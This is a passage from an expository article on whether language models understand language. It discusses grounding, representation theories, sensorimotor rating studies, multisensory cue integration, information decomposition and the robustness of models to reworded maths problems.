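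The second is understanding as reliability, meaning that one party can count on another to respond to a message in a certain way, whatever happens inside the other party. By this definition, even a table that listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation would count as understanding. Moore places Manning here, though the fit is loose because Manning defines understanding by connections, not behaviour.

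Moore defends the third account, understanding as representation. On this account, an agent understands a message if the message produces an internal state similar enough to the one the sender intended. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, as similarity does. A person who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. A thermostat's internal state follows the temperature but is not much like a person's idea of warmth.

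Moore holds that reliability is necessary for understanding and that matching representations are sufficient. He thinks mapping is neither necessary nor sufficient, because he rejects the idea that what people mean is separate from how they use words. Reliability is not sufficient, in his view, because people judge one another's understanding on the assumption that they are built alike. When Alisha writes "I'm unhappy" and Bowen asks why, she doesn't need to look inside his head to conclude that he understands, since he is built much as she is. Nobody can assume that about a chatbot, and programs have won the Loebner Prize, a competition modelled on Alan Turing's conversational test, by what Moore calls smoke and mirrors.

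If matching representations guarantee understanding, and understanding requires reliability, then anything with the right representations must be reliable. Moore can reconcile this with a model that answers a question but fails on a paraphrase. He defines understanding by what a particular message produces, so he can say that the first wording produced a suitable state and the second did not. Brittleness would then be evidence against the model's understanding of the messages it gets wrong, but would leave open how well it understood the others.

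Moore concluded that models understand parts of language, but poorly and not as people understand each other. His main reason was that their data leave out much of what human language depends on, including the senses, shared purposes and the passage of time. He expected a model trained on text and still images to do badly if someone pointed at a block in a picture of a tower and asked whether removing it would make the tower fall. He also expected models to miss the habit, common in Western countries, of associating earlier events with the left, because text seldom mentions it. He made these predictions in 2022 and did not report tests of them. As evidence that extra input channels did not solve the problem at the time, he cited a test of whether models could combine words and images correctly, on which the models performed at chance.

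Moore also doubted that larger models would close the gap. An American child has heard between 10 and 50 million words by the age of five, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 6,000 to 30,000 times as many. Because children also learn from what they see and do, Moore didn't conclude from this that models learn the wrong things. He worried instead about cost. By extending the trend in PaLM's scores, he estimated that perfect results on a range of English tasks would require a training run costing about a billion dollars, which he considered infeasible. The largest developers now spend far more than that on computing, which weakens this part of his argument but doesn't affect his point about missing data.

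### How a vector could be about something

Moore asks whether a model's internal states resemble a person's. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make those states about anything, and they give two conditions. First, the state must carry information about the thing it represents. Smoke meets this condition because fire causes it, but smoke does not represent fire and cannot misrepresent it. They therefore add a second condition, a history of selection in which the state persisted because carrying that information was useful.

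Their biological example is a group of neurons in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these neurons because their activity correlates with real edges. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and firing when there is no edge is an error. On this account, the possibility of error distinguishes representation from mere correlation.

Text-only models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. If developers reward a model for correct answers about which metals a magnet attracts, training will strengthen internal states that distinguish iron from copper, because the information in those states leads to true answers. In their 2026 post, they also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict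 legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the position, and researchers have found that some such models have an internal record of the board that affects the moves they produce.

Two readers object in comments on the post. Wolfgang Stegemann says that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal chain would not change this. Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour. Kryszak's objection is stronger, since the controller seems to meet both of the theory's conditions. Both objections are weaker if referring is a modest achievement, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not equate it with understanding.

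They also suggest that a model's states might represent features of the world that matter for prediction but don't match any human concept. If so, a model could satisfy their theory but do badly on Moore's, because its states would be about the world without resembling what a speaker had in mind.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument supports the idea that contact with the world comes in degrees. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings would predict the next few seconds of experience, much as a language model predicts the next token. It would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in rich detail, but it would have learned only from other people's records. They place text-only models, vision-language models and this imaginary network on a continuum, according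 to how much information about the world their training data contain.

### Space and colour in text-only models

Early experiments looked for this information in relations between words. For example, the color orange is closer to red than green is, and east is opposite west. If people's use of these words reflects such relations, the vectors a model learns for them might be arranged similarly. Coelho Mollo and Millière review several tests of this idea from 2021 and 2022.

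In 2021, Liétard and co-authors tried to recover the coordinates of cities and countries from the internal states of several language models, and to tell which countries share a border. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. In the same year, Abdou and co-authors found a structural correspondence between models' representations of colour terms and CIELAB, a system that arranges colours so that the distances between them reflect how different they look. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it was early evidence that some of this arrangement can be recovered from text. People blind from birth also learn about colour from text.

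Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such an arrangement. They gave models a few colour names with their computer display codes, such as red with the code for full red and no green or blue, and asked for the codes of other colours. In a second task, they drew small grids out of text characters and showed models which positions counted as left, right, north or south. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did well with new colours and new grids. It could even handle rotated grids, which smaller models could not.

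The labelled examples in these prompts matter because a map of colours or directions keeps its internal relations when someone rotates it. Relations alone therefore cannot determine which way is north, but a few labelled cases can. GPT-3 seems to have learned enough structure from text to infer much of the rest from those cases, as Manning's account would lead one to expect. This is also compatible with Harnad's view that a small stock of grounded words could support all the others, although he would not accept that Patel and Pavlick's labels grounded anything, since they were themselves text.

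### What models recover of human concepts

In 2025, Xu and co-authors published a broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using two large collections of people's numerical ratings of English words. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), explains the choice of data. The Glasgow Norms cover 5,553 words on nine scales, including pleasantness and familiarity, with an average of 33 raters per word. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms record how strongly people associate a word with each sense and with actions by different parts of the body. The analysis covered 4,442 words.

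*Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes the Lancaster collection, which contains averaged ratings from 3,500 people for 39,707 words. Six scales concern perception: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and the sense of one's internal bodily state. The other five concern actions by the hand or arm, foot or leg, head, torso, and mouth or throat. To get a model's ratings, researchers usually adapt the instructions for human raters and ask for a number, for example between 0 and 5.

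Xu and co-authors report that models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor features of human concepts but not sensorimotor ones. This fits the view that text gives partial understanding, since text supplies some parts of a concept well and other parts badly, and the weak parts are those that people seem to learn with their bodies. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest that models can help psychologists separate what language and the senses each contribute to a concept, which is hard to do in people because the two develop together.

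The pattern needs some qualification. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models also anchor abstract concepts differently from humans, even though text might be expected to come closest to being sufficient for those concepts. And a model that fails to reproduce sensory ratings may still have some sensory information. *Words that make SENSE* cites several earlier studies that found correlations between word vectors and people's perceptual experience.

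Fine-tuning provides another reason for caution. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes models as struggling to judge the sensorimotor strength of single words, which fits the idea that a lack of grounding limits them. But it also cites a study in which fine-tuning on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' judgements. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) investigates how such improvements arise. The extra training supplies numerical ratings but no sensory input. Since the ratings are reports of human experience, they may have taught the models facts that their original text lacked, or the models may already have had the information and learned only how to express it on the scale. If so, the low scores would reflect poor performance rather than a lack of underlying capacity.

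### How a link forms inside a model

Ratings measure what a model produces but not how it produces it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of small models during training. Floridi and colleagues dismiss this experiment as linking one human-made representation to another. The models were trained on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. Wu and colleagues gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training nothing in a model connected "book" in the notes with "book" in speech.

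A scene might mention a child asking for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", a logarithmic measure of error like the one used in training. They then replaced the book in the scene with something else, such as a toy, and measured again. The increase in surprisal is the grounding information gain. If a model gave "book" a probability of 0.02 after the matching scene and 0.005 after the other, the gain would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. They averaged the gain over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and 99 mismatched alternatives for each context.

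The gain grew during training in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. It barely appeared in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. To test whether the models had only memorised which tokens occur together, the researchers checked how well co-occurrence in the training data predicted the gain for each word. In transformers and Mamba-2, co-occurrence explained more and more of the gain early in training, then less and less as the gain continued to rise, so co-occurrence alone cannot account for all of it.

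The link depended on particular attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Wu and colleagues identified heads, mostly in the middle layers, that passed information from the scene word to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. They switched these heads off after 20,000 training steps.

| Condition | Average surprisal of the correct word |
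|---|---|
| Model left intact | 4.77 |
| Identified heads switched off (about seven) | 5.62 |
| Same number of random heads switched off | 4.76 |

If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 0.8% to about 0.4%. Switching off random heads instead made almost no difference, so the heads under study contribute to the prediction. A correlation between internal states and words could not have shown this.

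Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, using an image-processing network that had never been trained on text. They created mismatches by painting over the relevant object with another program. The gain was somewhat smaller but developed in a similar way, and switching off the corresponding heads again did more harm than switching off random ones. They also found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale vision-language model, but did not test them systematically.

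Wu and colleagues showed that ordinary next-token training can build a specific mechanism for using one source of information to predict words from another. That makes it harder to describe models as mere tables of which words occur together. Despite its title, though, the study does not show that a text-only model's words refer to things. In the first version, the "environment" is itself text, which Wu and colleagues call a proxy, and they say one can also see the experiment as a study of how models connect symbols with each other. In the second version, the model is no longer text-only.

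### Whether a good correlation amounts to understanding

Much of the evidence on sensory knowledge comes from comparing models' ratings with people's. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), for example, uses ratings of how strongly words involve each sense. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores differences in level, so a model that rated every word one point higher than people do would still have a correlation of 1.

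A high correlation also says little about robustness. Suppose researchers ask a model to rate the same words under two versions of the instructions, A and B, and compare both sets with human ratings, H. Mathematics sets a lower limit on how well the two sets must agree with each other:

r(A, B) ≥ r(A, H) × r(B, H) − √[(1 − r(A, H)²) × (1 − r(B, H)²)]

If two sets of a model's ratings each correlate with human ratings at 0.8, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28. At 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. Changing the instructions could therefore change many of the model's individual ratings without changing its agreement with people. Real models may well do better than these minimums, but researchers would have to compare the two sets directly to find out, because a single correlation with human ratings cannot show it.

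Even stable ratings would not settle the philosophical dispute. A model could learn that perfume has a strong smell from sentences that say so. On Manning's account, this knowledge is part of understanding "perfume". Harnad would say that the model has only connected one ungrounded word with others. Both would expect some correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, so finding one cannot show who is right. Hardly anyone in the debate claims that text contains no information about sensory properties, which is the position a correlation would count against.

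*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a more useful comparison, between the concepts of an ungrounded model and those of a grounded one. If researchers find no measurable difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the questions at hand. If they find differences, the two models cannot be equally good accounts of the human mind, and new data from people should show which is better. To address robustness, the comparison would also have to test both models with changed wording, since they might have equally good concepts on average but differ in how consistently they apply them.

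The partial view also implies that text-only models should do worst on matters people rarely put into words, such as how much force it takes to open a jar, and fail less often on subjects people have written about at length. If the trouble is missing knowledge, a model should tend to fail on the same questions however they are phrased. A reader who has never learned whether a shehnai has a reed will not know the answer under any wording. A model that failed this way would, in the terms used earlier, lack competence on some questions without being brittle.

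A defender of the view could explain some brittleness by sparse connections in the model. Someone who knows the shehnai only from a novel might recognise it as "the pipe they play at weddings" but not as "the Indian oboe". But this explanation works best for rare words. Everyday words and their synonyms appear together in a great many contexts, so their connections should be dense. If a model loses a right answer when one common word replaces another, the cause is unlikely to be a gap in what text can teach.

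## The view that several overlapping senses make understanding stable

When a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after a word is replaced with a common synonym, it may know enough about the subject but have only one source of information about it. Supporters of this view think that other senses would add sources and so make the model's understanding more stable.

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) make a wider case for giving models more senses. They sort language learners into five "world scopes", each adding a kind of experience to the one before. Their test question is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

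| World scope | What the learner has | What it might pick up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A curated collection of text | All three words are nouns for things one can hold |
| 2. Internet | Text on an enormous scale | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Sights and sounds as well | An orange gives way more easily than a baseball |
| 4. Embodiment | The ability to act on things | How much force each can take, and that oranges and bananas both peel |
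| 5. Social | Other people to deal with | That "BULL" painted on a fence warns of an animal on the far side |

Bisk and colleagues placed most language research of the time in the second scope. They argued that text leaves out much because writers assume everyone sees and hears the same things. A model trained on vast amounts of video should do better on "Will this car fit through that tunnel?", but it would probably still fail on whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it has never thrown either.

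They also thought that training on text was reaching diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored only 8 percentage points higher than earlier models about a tenth its size, and it still missed about a quarter of the items. This argument looks weaker now, since language models went on improving for years. However, many later models also trained on images, so their progress does not show that text alone was enough.

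Most of this argument is about missing knowledge rather than brittleness. Bisk and colleagues mention the overlap between senses only briefly, when they say that a learner can get much more from its data by cross-referencing one sense with another.

Trott argues in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if a system has only one source of information about a thing and that source fails, its whole representation of the thing is distorted. With several sources, the others can take over, and because they are correlated, one can help fill gaps in another. Trott suggests that this might greatly reduce the tendency of language models and image-recognition models to fail under slight changes. He offers it as a way of thinking about the problem and reports no test of it.

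### How people combine two senses

Experiments on human perception give the idea its best support. Ernst (2006), in *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration*, describes a carpenter hammering a nail, who can see where the nail is and feel where the hand holding it is. If one estimate is missing, the carpenter can use the other, and the two combined are more precise than either alone.

The best way to combine them is a weighted average. Each estimate has a variance, σ², which measures how much it scatters around the true value, and its weight is proportional to 1/σ²:

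combined estimate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

Suppose somebody judges the height of a block with a standard deviation of 1 mm by sight and 2 mm by touch. The variances are 1 and 4, so their inverses are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25. Weighting each sense by its share of that total gives sight a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. If the block looks 50 mm high and feels 55 mm high, the combined estimate is 51 mm. Its variance is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the standard deviation falls only from 1 mm for sight alone to about 0.89 mm. Combining two equally precise senses would cut the variance in half.

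Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule in an experiment published in 2002. Four people compared the sizes of virtual bars that they saw through stereo goggles, felt through devices attached to a finger and thumb, or both saw and felt. The researchers first measured how precise each sense was alone and used the results to predict the weights. The rule predicted a weight for vision of 0.78 with a clear picture and 0.16 with the most visual noise. People's judgements followed these predictions closely and were more precise with both senses than with either one. The gain in precision matters because switching between sight and touch could have produced the same average weights, but not the greater precision.

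### When one of the senses is wrong

*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* explains that this rule is optimal only if each sense is right on average and the errors of the two are independent. Suppose a distorting lens makes the block look 10 mm too high. Sight has a weight of 0.8, so the combined estimate is 8 mm too high, whereas touch alone would typically have been off by about 2 mm. If touch had been wrong by 10 mm instead, the combined estimate would have moved by only 2 mm. Averaging therefore hardly protects people against faults in the sense they rely on most, though it protects them fairly well against faults in the other.

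The fault should at least be easy to notice. The difference between the two estimates normally has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.24 mm. A gap of 10 mm is about 4.5 times that, and one so large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. But a person can notice the gap only if the brain keeps the two estimates separate. Ernst points out that if the brain fused them completely, an object that looked large and felt small would seem the same as one that looked and felt medium-sized. He and his colleagues found that people fuse sight and touch less tightly than two visual cues to the slant of a surface. He suggests that the relation between sight and touch changes more often, so the brain needs to detect conflicts between them.

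Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied what people do as the gap grows. Nineteen people saw a brief visual pattern and heard a burst of noise at the same moment. Each came from one of five positions, and the participants pressed buttons to say where the sight and the sound had been. Körding and colleagues compared the answers with those of an ideal observer who first works out the probability, p, that the two have a common cause, and then locates the sound as follows:

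position of sound = p × (estimate from both senses) + (1 − p) × (estimate from hearing alone)

When sight and sound are far apart, p is small and vision has little influence. This model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's responses, compared with 56% for a model that always fused the two senses. Vision was much more precise than hearing, with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees against 9, so the inverse-variance rule would have given it about 95% of the weight. Its actual influence was much smaller and shrank as the gap widened. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* likewise concludes that the older weighting models work for small discrepancies but offer no principled account of conflicting signals.

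Neither sense was faulty in this experiment. The sight and the sound often did come from different places, so people were right to separate them. When two senses give different estimates of the same thing, it is harder to tell which is wrong, because a 10 mm gap looks the same either way. Past precision can mislead. A person who rejected touch because it is usually less precise would keep the faulty visual estimate from the distorting lens. A third source can show which estimate is wrong by agreeing with the other, hence the old adage that sailors should take one chronometer or three, but never two.

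### Why independent failures matter

Suppose three channels answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two channels are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single channel.

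| How the channels fail | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| A shared fault hits all three 5% of the time, and other failures are independent | 5.8% |
| Always together | 10% |

In the middle row, each channel is still wrong 10% of the time, but sharing about half the failures doubles the error rate of the vote. Two channels with independent failures would disagree 18% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time. A system that answered only when they agreed would make few mistakes, but it would often give no answer.

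Text and images are promising to combine because damage to one, such as a spelling mistake or glare on a photograph, doesn't damage the other. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a written question that contains the misspelling "sknuks". The accompanying picture shows a skunk, so a vision-language model has enough information to work out the intended word.

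To provide more practice with such overlap, Ryan and colleagues had models caption some of their training images and added the captions to the training text. They report that this reduced errors caused by the images by up to 38.3% and improved consistency by 16.8%. The training may have taught the models to use both channels more evenly, but the captions could not add independent information about the images, because a model that mistakes a skunk for a cat will repeat the mistake in its caption.

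### What remains when a channel is lost

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, provide a way to describe how channels overlap. Let Y be the answer, and let X₁ and X₂ be two channels. The mutual information I(X₁; Y) is the average amount by which learning X₁ reduces uncertainty about Y. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Williams and Beer divide the information in the two channels together into four parts:

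I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant information, which either channel provides on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second channels. S is the synergy, which is available only from the two together. Each channel alone provides its unique part and the redundant part, so I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁. A system that loses the second channel keeps R + U₁ and loses U₂ + S.

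*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundancy with two letters that contain the same message, and synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Williams and Beer work through a mixed case, which we can picture as a machine that is equally likely to be working normally, overheating or leaking. A light comes on only when it overheats, and a buzzer sounds only when it leaks. The table gives amounts in bits and assumes that the message in the letters is a single yes or no.

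| Case | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Total | Left without channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message in both letters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Message only in letter 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypted message and key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light (1) and buzzer (2) | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.585 | 0.918 |

If the buzzer breaks and the operator knows it, the light still shows whether the machine is overheating. When the light is off, the operator can no longer tell a normal machine from a leaking one. The light alone provides 0.918 of the original 1.585 bits, or about 58%.

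Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to dividing up the total and find no consensus on which is best. One complaint about Williams and Beer's own measure is that it assigns a full bit of redundancy to two unrelated coin tosses when the target is the pair of results. Another measure could therefore give different values of R, U and S for the light and buzzer. The decomposition helps explain the loss when the buzzer is removed, but the size of that loss does not depend on which measure is used. The amount left is the mutual information between the light and the state of the machine, which can be calculated without the decomposition.

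These figures apply to a missing channel. If someone alters one of the two identical letters, the reader has two contradictory messages and no way to tell which is correct. The figures also describe the information in the data, which a model may not use. According to Ryan and colleagues, developers often design training sets for vision-language models with little overlap between text and image, to force the models to use the picture. A model trained this way has had little training in using one channel to compensate for the other.

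The decomposition also shows a tension in the case for more senses. Bisk and colleagues' most persuasive examples, such as how hard one can squeeze an orange, concern information that only one sense provides. That information makes the sense worth adding, but no other source can replace it when the sense fails. A sense that only repeats what the text contains is a better backup, though the model learns less from it.

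How much overlap there is also depends on the word. Trott cites a 2018 estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that a five-word utterance has a 95% chance of containing a word as abstract as "freedom". A picture or sound seems unlikely to make a model's understanding of "maybe" or "irrelevant" more stable. Trott also describes a 2018 model that used both a large body of text and Google's images to predict how similar people find pairs of words. It did best on concrete words when it relied mainly on images, and on abstract words when it relied mainly on text.

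### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People born blind show what happens to understanding when one channel is missing. Trott reports that several studies since the 1980s have found that blind people's judgements of which colours are similar often correlate well with those of sighted people, though they tend to vary more. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim and co-authors asked blind and sighted people to name a common colour of things such as strawberries, trousers and stop signs, and to judge how likely two examples of each thing were to be the same colour.

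Sighted people agreed more about the specific colours than blind people did. On the second question, the two groups did equally well. Both said that two strawberries or two fire engines are more likely to match in colour than two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons, such as natural growth or the need for something to be visible. Almost all the sighted participants said that polar bears' white fur hides them in snow. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black to absorb heat. Their reasoning was sound, and polar bears do have black skin under their fur, but seeing one would have corrected their belief about its colour.

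These results suggest that people can understand what a sense reveals without having that sense. Colour is a hard test because touch and hearing offer almost no information about it. Most of this knowledge must therefore have come from other people's words and from reasoning about them, which gives some support to the view that text can teach a great deal.

A supporter of overlapping senses can reply that language is the backup channel here. It carries much of what sight would have provided, and blind people's errors are, as one would expect, about specific colours that people seldom mention. Blind people also have other senses, bodies and companions, which a text-only model lacks. Kim and her co-authors argue that people fit what they hear into causal theories and that text-analysis programs do not. Newer models may differ less from people in this respect. Even so, blind people's success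 doesn't show that a system with no grounding would do as well, because they have plenty of grounding from other sources.

The evidence also reveals little about stability. Blind people's judgements of colour similarity vary more than sighted people's, which might mean that a missing sense makes knowledge less stable, but might only reflect differences in what people have been told. To test robustness, researchers would need to ask each person the same question in several ways. People blind from birth have also never relied on sight, so studying them cannot show what happens when a system loses a channel it has learned to depend on.

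### Two claims about extra channels

The claim that more senses would make models robust could mean two things. Extra channels might help while they are in use, as when a picture of a skunk accompanies a misspelled question. Or training with extra channels might improve a model's internal representations, so that it performs better even when it later receives only text.

Research on human perception supports the first claim. Ernst and Banks's volunteers were more precise while they could both see and feel the bar, but nobody tested whether this made them better afterwards at understanding the word "bar". Trott's argument about failing inputs also supports the first claim. But when he extends it to language models that fail after slight changes to a question, he needs the second claim, unless the reworded questions come with pictures. A model that receives only a sentence has no other channel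 to correct a misreading of it.

Bisk and colleagues expect a learner that can see and hear to generalise better than any text-only system, most clearly in unfamiliar situations but also on existing tests, many of which supply only text. Images could improve results on text-only tests by helping a model organise its words. For example, "sofa" and "couch" go with the same photographs, so training on images should draw their vectors together and make the model treat the two words alike.

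However, the words also appear in much the same sentences, so text already draws their vectors together. Earlier research had found that language models and image models trained separately come to arrange the same items in similar ways. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) compared such models using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and reduced what the two channels had in common by deleting letters from the text and replacing pixels with noise. The more they did this, the less similar the models' arrangements could become. If text and image models converge on what the two channels share, pictures may add least to a text model's representations where the overlap is greatest. Pictures would still add facts that nobody writes down, but those would mainly extend what the model knows.

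To test the second claim directly, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their training included images, then give both the same reworded questions as text. To test the first claim, they would need to supply several channels at once and damage one of them.

### Redundancy within text

Text already contains some redundancy. Many people describe the same event in different words, and translations express the same content in different languages. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues treat two languages as a pair of similar modalities, and text and video as a less similar pair. A translation can also resolve an ambiguity in the original, as when French translates the English word "bank" as "banque" for the business or "rive" for the side of a river.

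Paraphrases can also serve as a backup while a model is in use. The hypothetical model discussed earlier answered 90 of 100 questions correctly in each of five wordings, but only 70 correctly in every wording. Because it answered each question correctly in at least three wordings, taking the majority answer across all five would give 100 right answers. A model that failed the same 10 questions in every wording would stay at 90. Voting over paraphrases can therefore repair brittleness without adding a sense, as long as the rewordings keep the meaning and the errors don't fall on the same questions each time, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

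However, errors in text are often shared. A thousand web pages that copy the same false claim protect a model from error no better than one page would, and a machine translation of the claim repeats the error in another language. More text also doesn't help when the answer isn't in the text. Ryan and colleagues give the example of three questions about a photograph of a noodle dish: whether it contains food, whether the item is edible and whether it is safe to eat. A model that cannot see the photograph gets no information about what is on the plate from the repeated questions.

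## What small changes to the input do to language models

Taking a majority vote over paraphrases helps only if a model's mistakes change with the wording. Researchers have tested this by changing questions slightly and checking whether the model still answers correctly, and the results depend heavily on the kind of change. The first row of the table below paraphrases a school problem that Kutakh (2026) gave to a model in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, and the other rows are made-up variants.

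| Change | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mike has 5 pen pals and drops 2 of them. The others each send him 2 letters a week, 5 pages long, and he replies at the same length. A page takes him 6 minutes. How many hours a week does he write? | 3 |
| Rewording | Mike used to have 5 pen pals but no longer writes to 2 of them. Each of the rest posts him a pair of 5-page letters every week, and his replies are just as long. If he needs 6 minutes per page, how many hours of writing is that a week? | 3 |
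| New names and numbers | Priya has 7 pen pals and drops 3 of them. The others each send her 3 letters a week, 4 pages long, and she replies at the same length. A page takes her 5 minutes. How many hours a week does she write? | 4 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Four of the pages he receives are blue." | 3 |
| Reordering | A page takes Mike 6 minutes. His pen pals each send him 2 letters a week, 5 pages long, and he replies at the same length. He had 5 pen pals but has dropped 2. How many hours a week does he write? | 3 |
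| Altered format | The original as a bulleted list, one sentence to a line | 3 |
| Typing errors | "Mkie has 5 pen plas and drops 2 of thme…" | 3 |

Changing the numbers in a problem changes the right answer, so it is not strictly a perturbation, but the reasoning stays the same. A person who can solve the original can solve every version, and would hardly notice some of the changes.

### Earlier results, now mostly history

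In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to short reading passages. If the question was which city hosted a fair in 1990, the added sentence might name the city that hosted another fair in 1991. The average score of sixteen published question-answering programs fell from 75% to 36%. Those programs were far smaller than today's language models.

The best-known test of this kind for large language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors published in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school math problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. According to Kutakh, scores on the new versions differed from scores on the originals by up to 15%. Scores fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

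Critics also questioned the statistics in GSM-Symbolic, because scores on small sets of questions vary by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Its score on any one set will usually be between 84% and 96%, even if changing the names and numbers doesn't affect how well it does. Chance can therefore explain a 3-point drop, but not a 65-point drop.

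Other early studies altered format, order and spelling. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, cites a study in which changing only the format shifted accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. In another, reordering the premises of deductive problems cut accuracy by over 30%. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, cite a study in which single-character typos lowered the GSM8K score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 38.6%.

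### School problems and newer models

Kutakh repeated the test with new names and numbers on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. When the model reasoned in ordinary words, it correctly answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. It answered only the original correctly in 18 pairs, and only the altered version in 5. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time, so the effect is small but may well be real. However, many pairs came from the same template, which weakens the evidence. GSM-Symbolic has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on similar problems.

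Kutakh also had the model write Python code to do the sums. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when it wrote a single program and by 1.4 points when it worked step by step, so code did not make it steadier. On one problem, all three methods gave about 162 instead of 342 every time, so the model lacked competence on that problem but was not brittle.

On another problem, the code-writing methods were almost always right on the original but failed on 9 of 11 altered versions. In the problem, a man buys cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could refer to the cannoli he has just bought or to all the cannoli he has. Some of these failures may therefore come from reading an ambiguous sentence differently rather than from misunderstanding a clear one.

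Golsefid tested more kinds of change in August 2026, starting from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote 5,673 variants at five levels of severity. Automatic checks, some using language models, removed those that altered the numbers or the meaning. This left 4,473 variants, including some that deliberately had no answer. Golsefid gave these to OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Phi-4 mini.

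Golsefid's main measure, stability, is a form of accuracy that gives more weight to heavily changed questions. If 80% of the text still matches the original, the question has a weight of 0.2. Suppose a model gets that question right but misses another with a weight of 0.6. Its accuracy on the two is 50%, but its stability is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 25%. The first row of the next table gives ordinary accuracy on the unchanged problems, and the other rows give stability.

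| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors and similar noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Altered format | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
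| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

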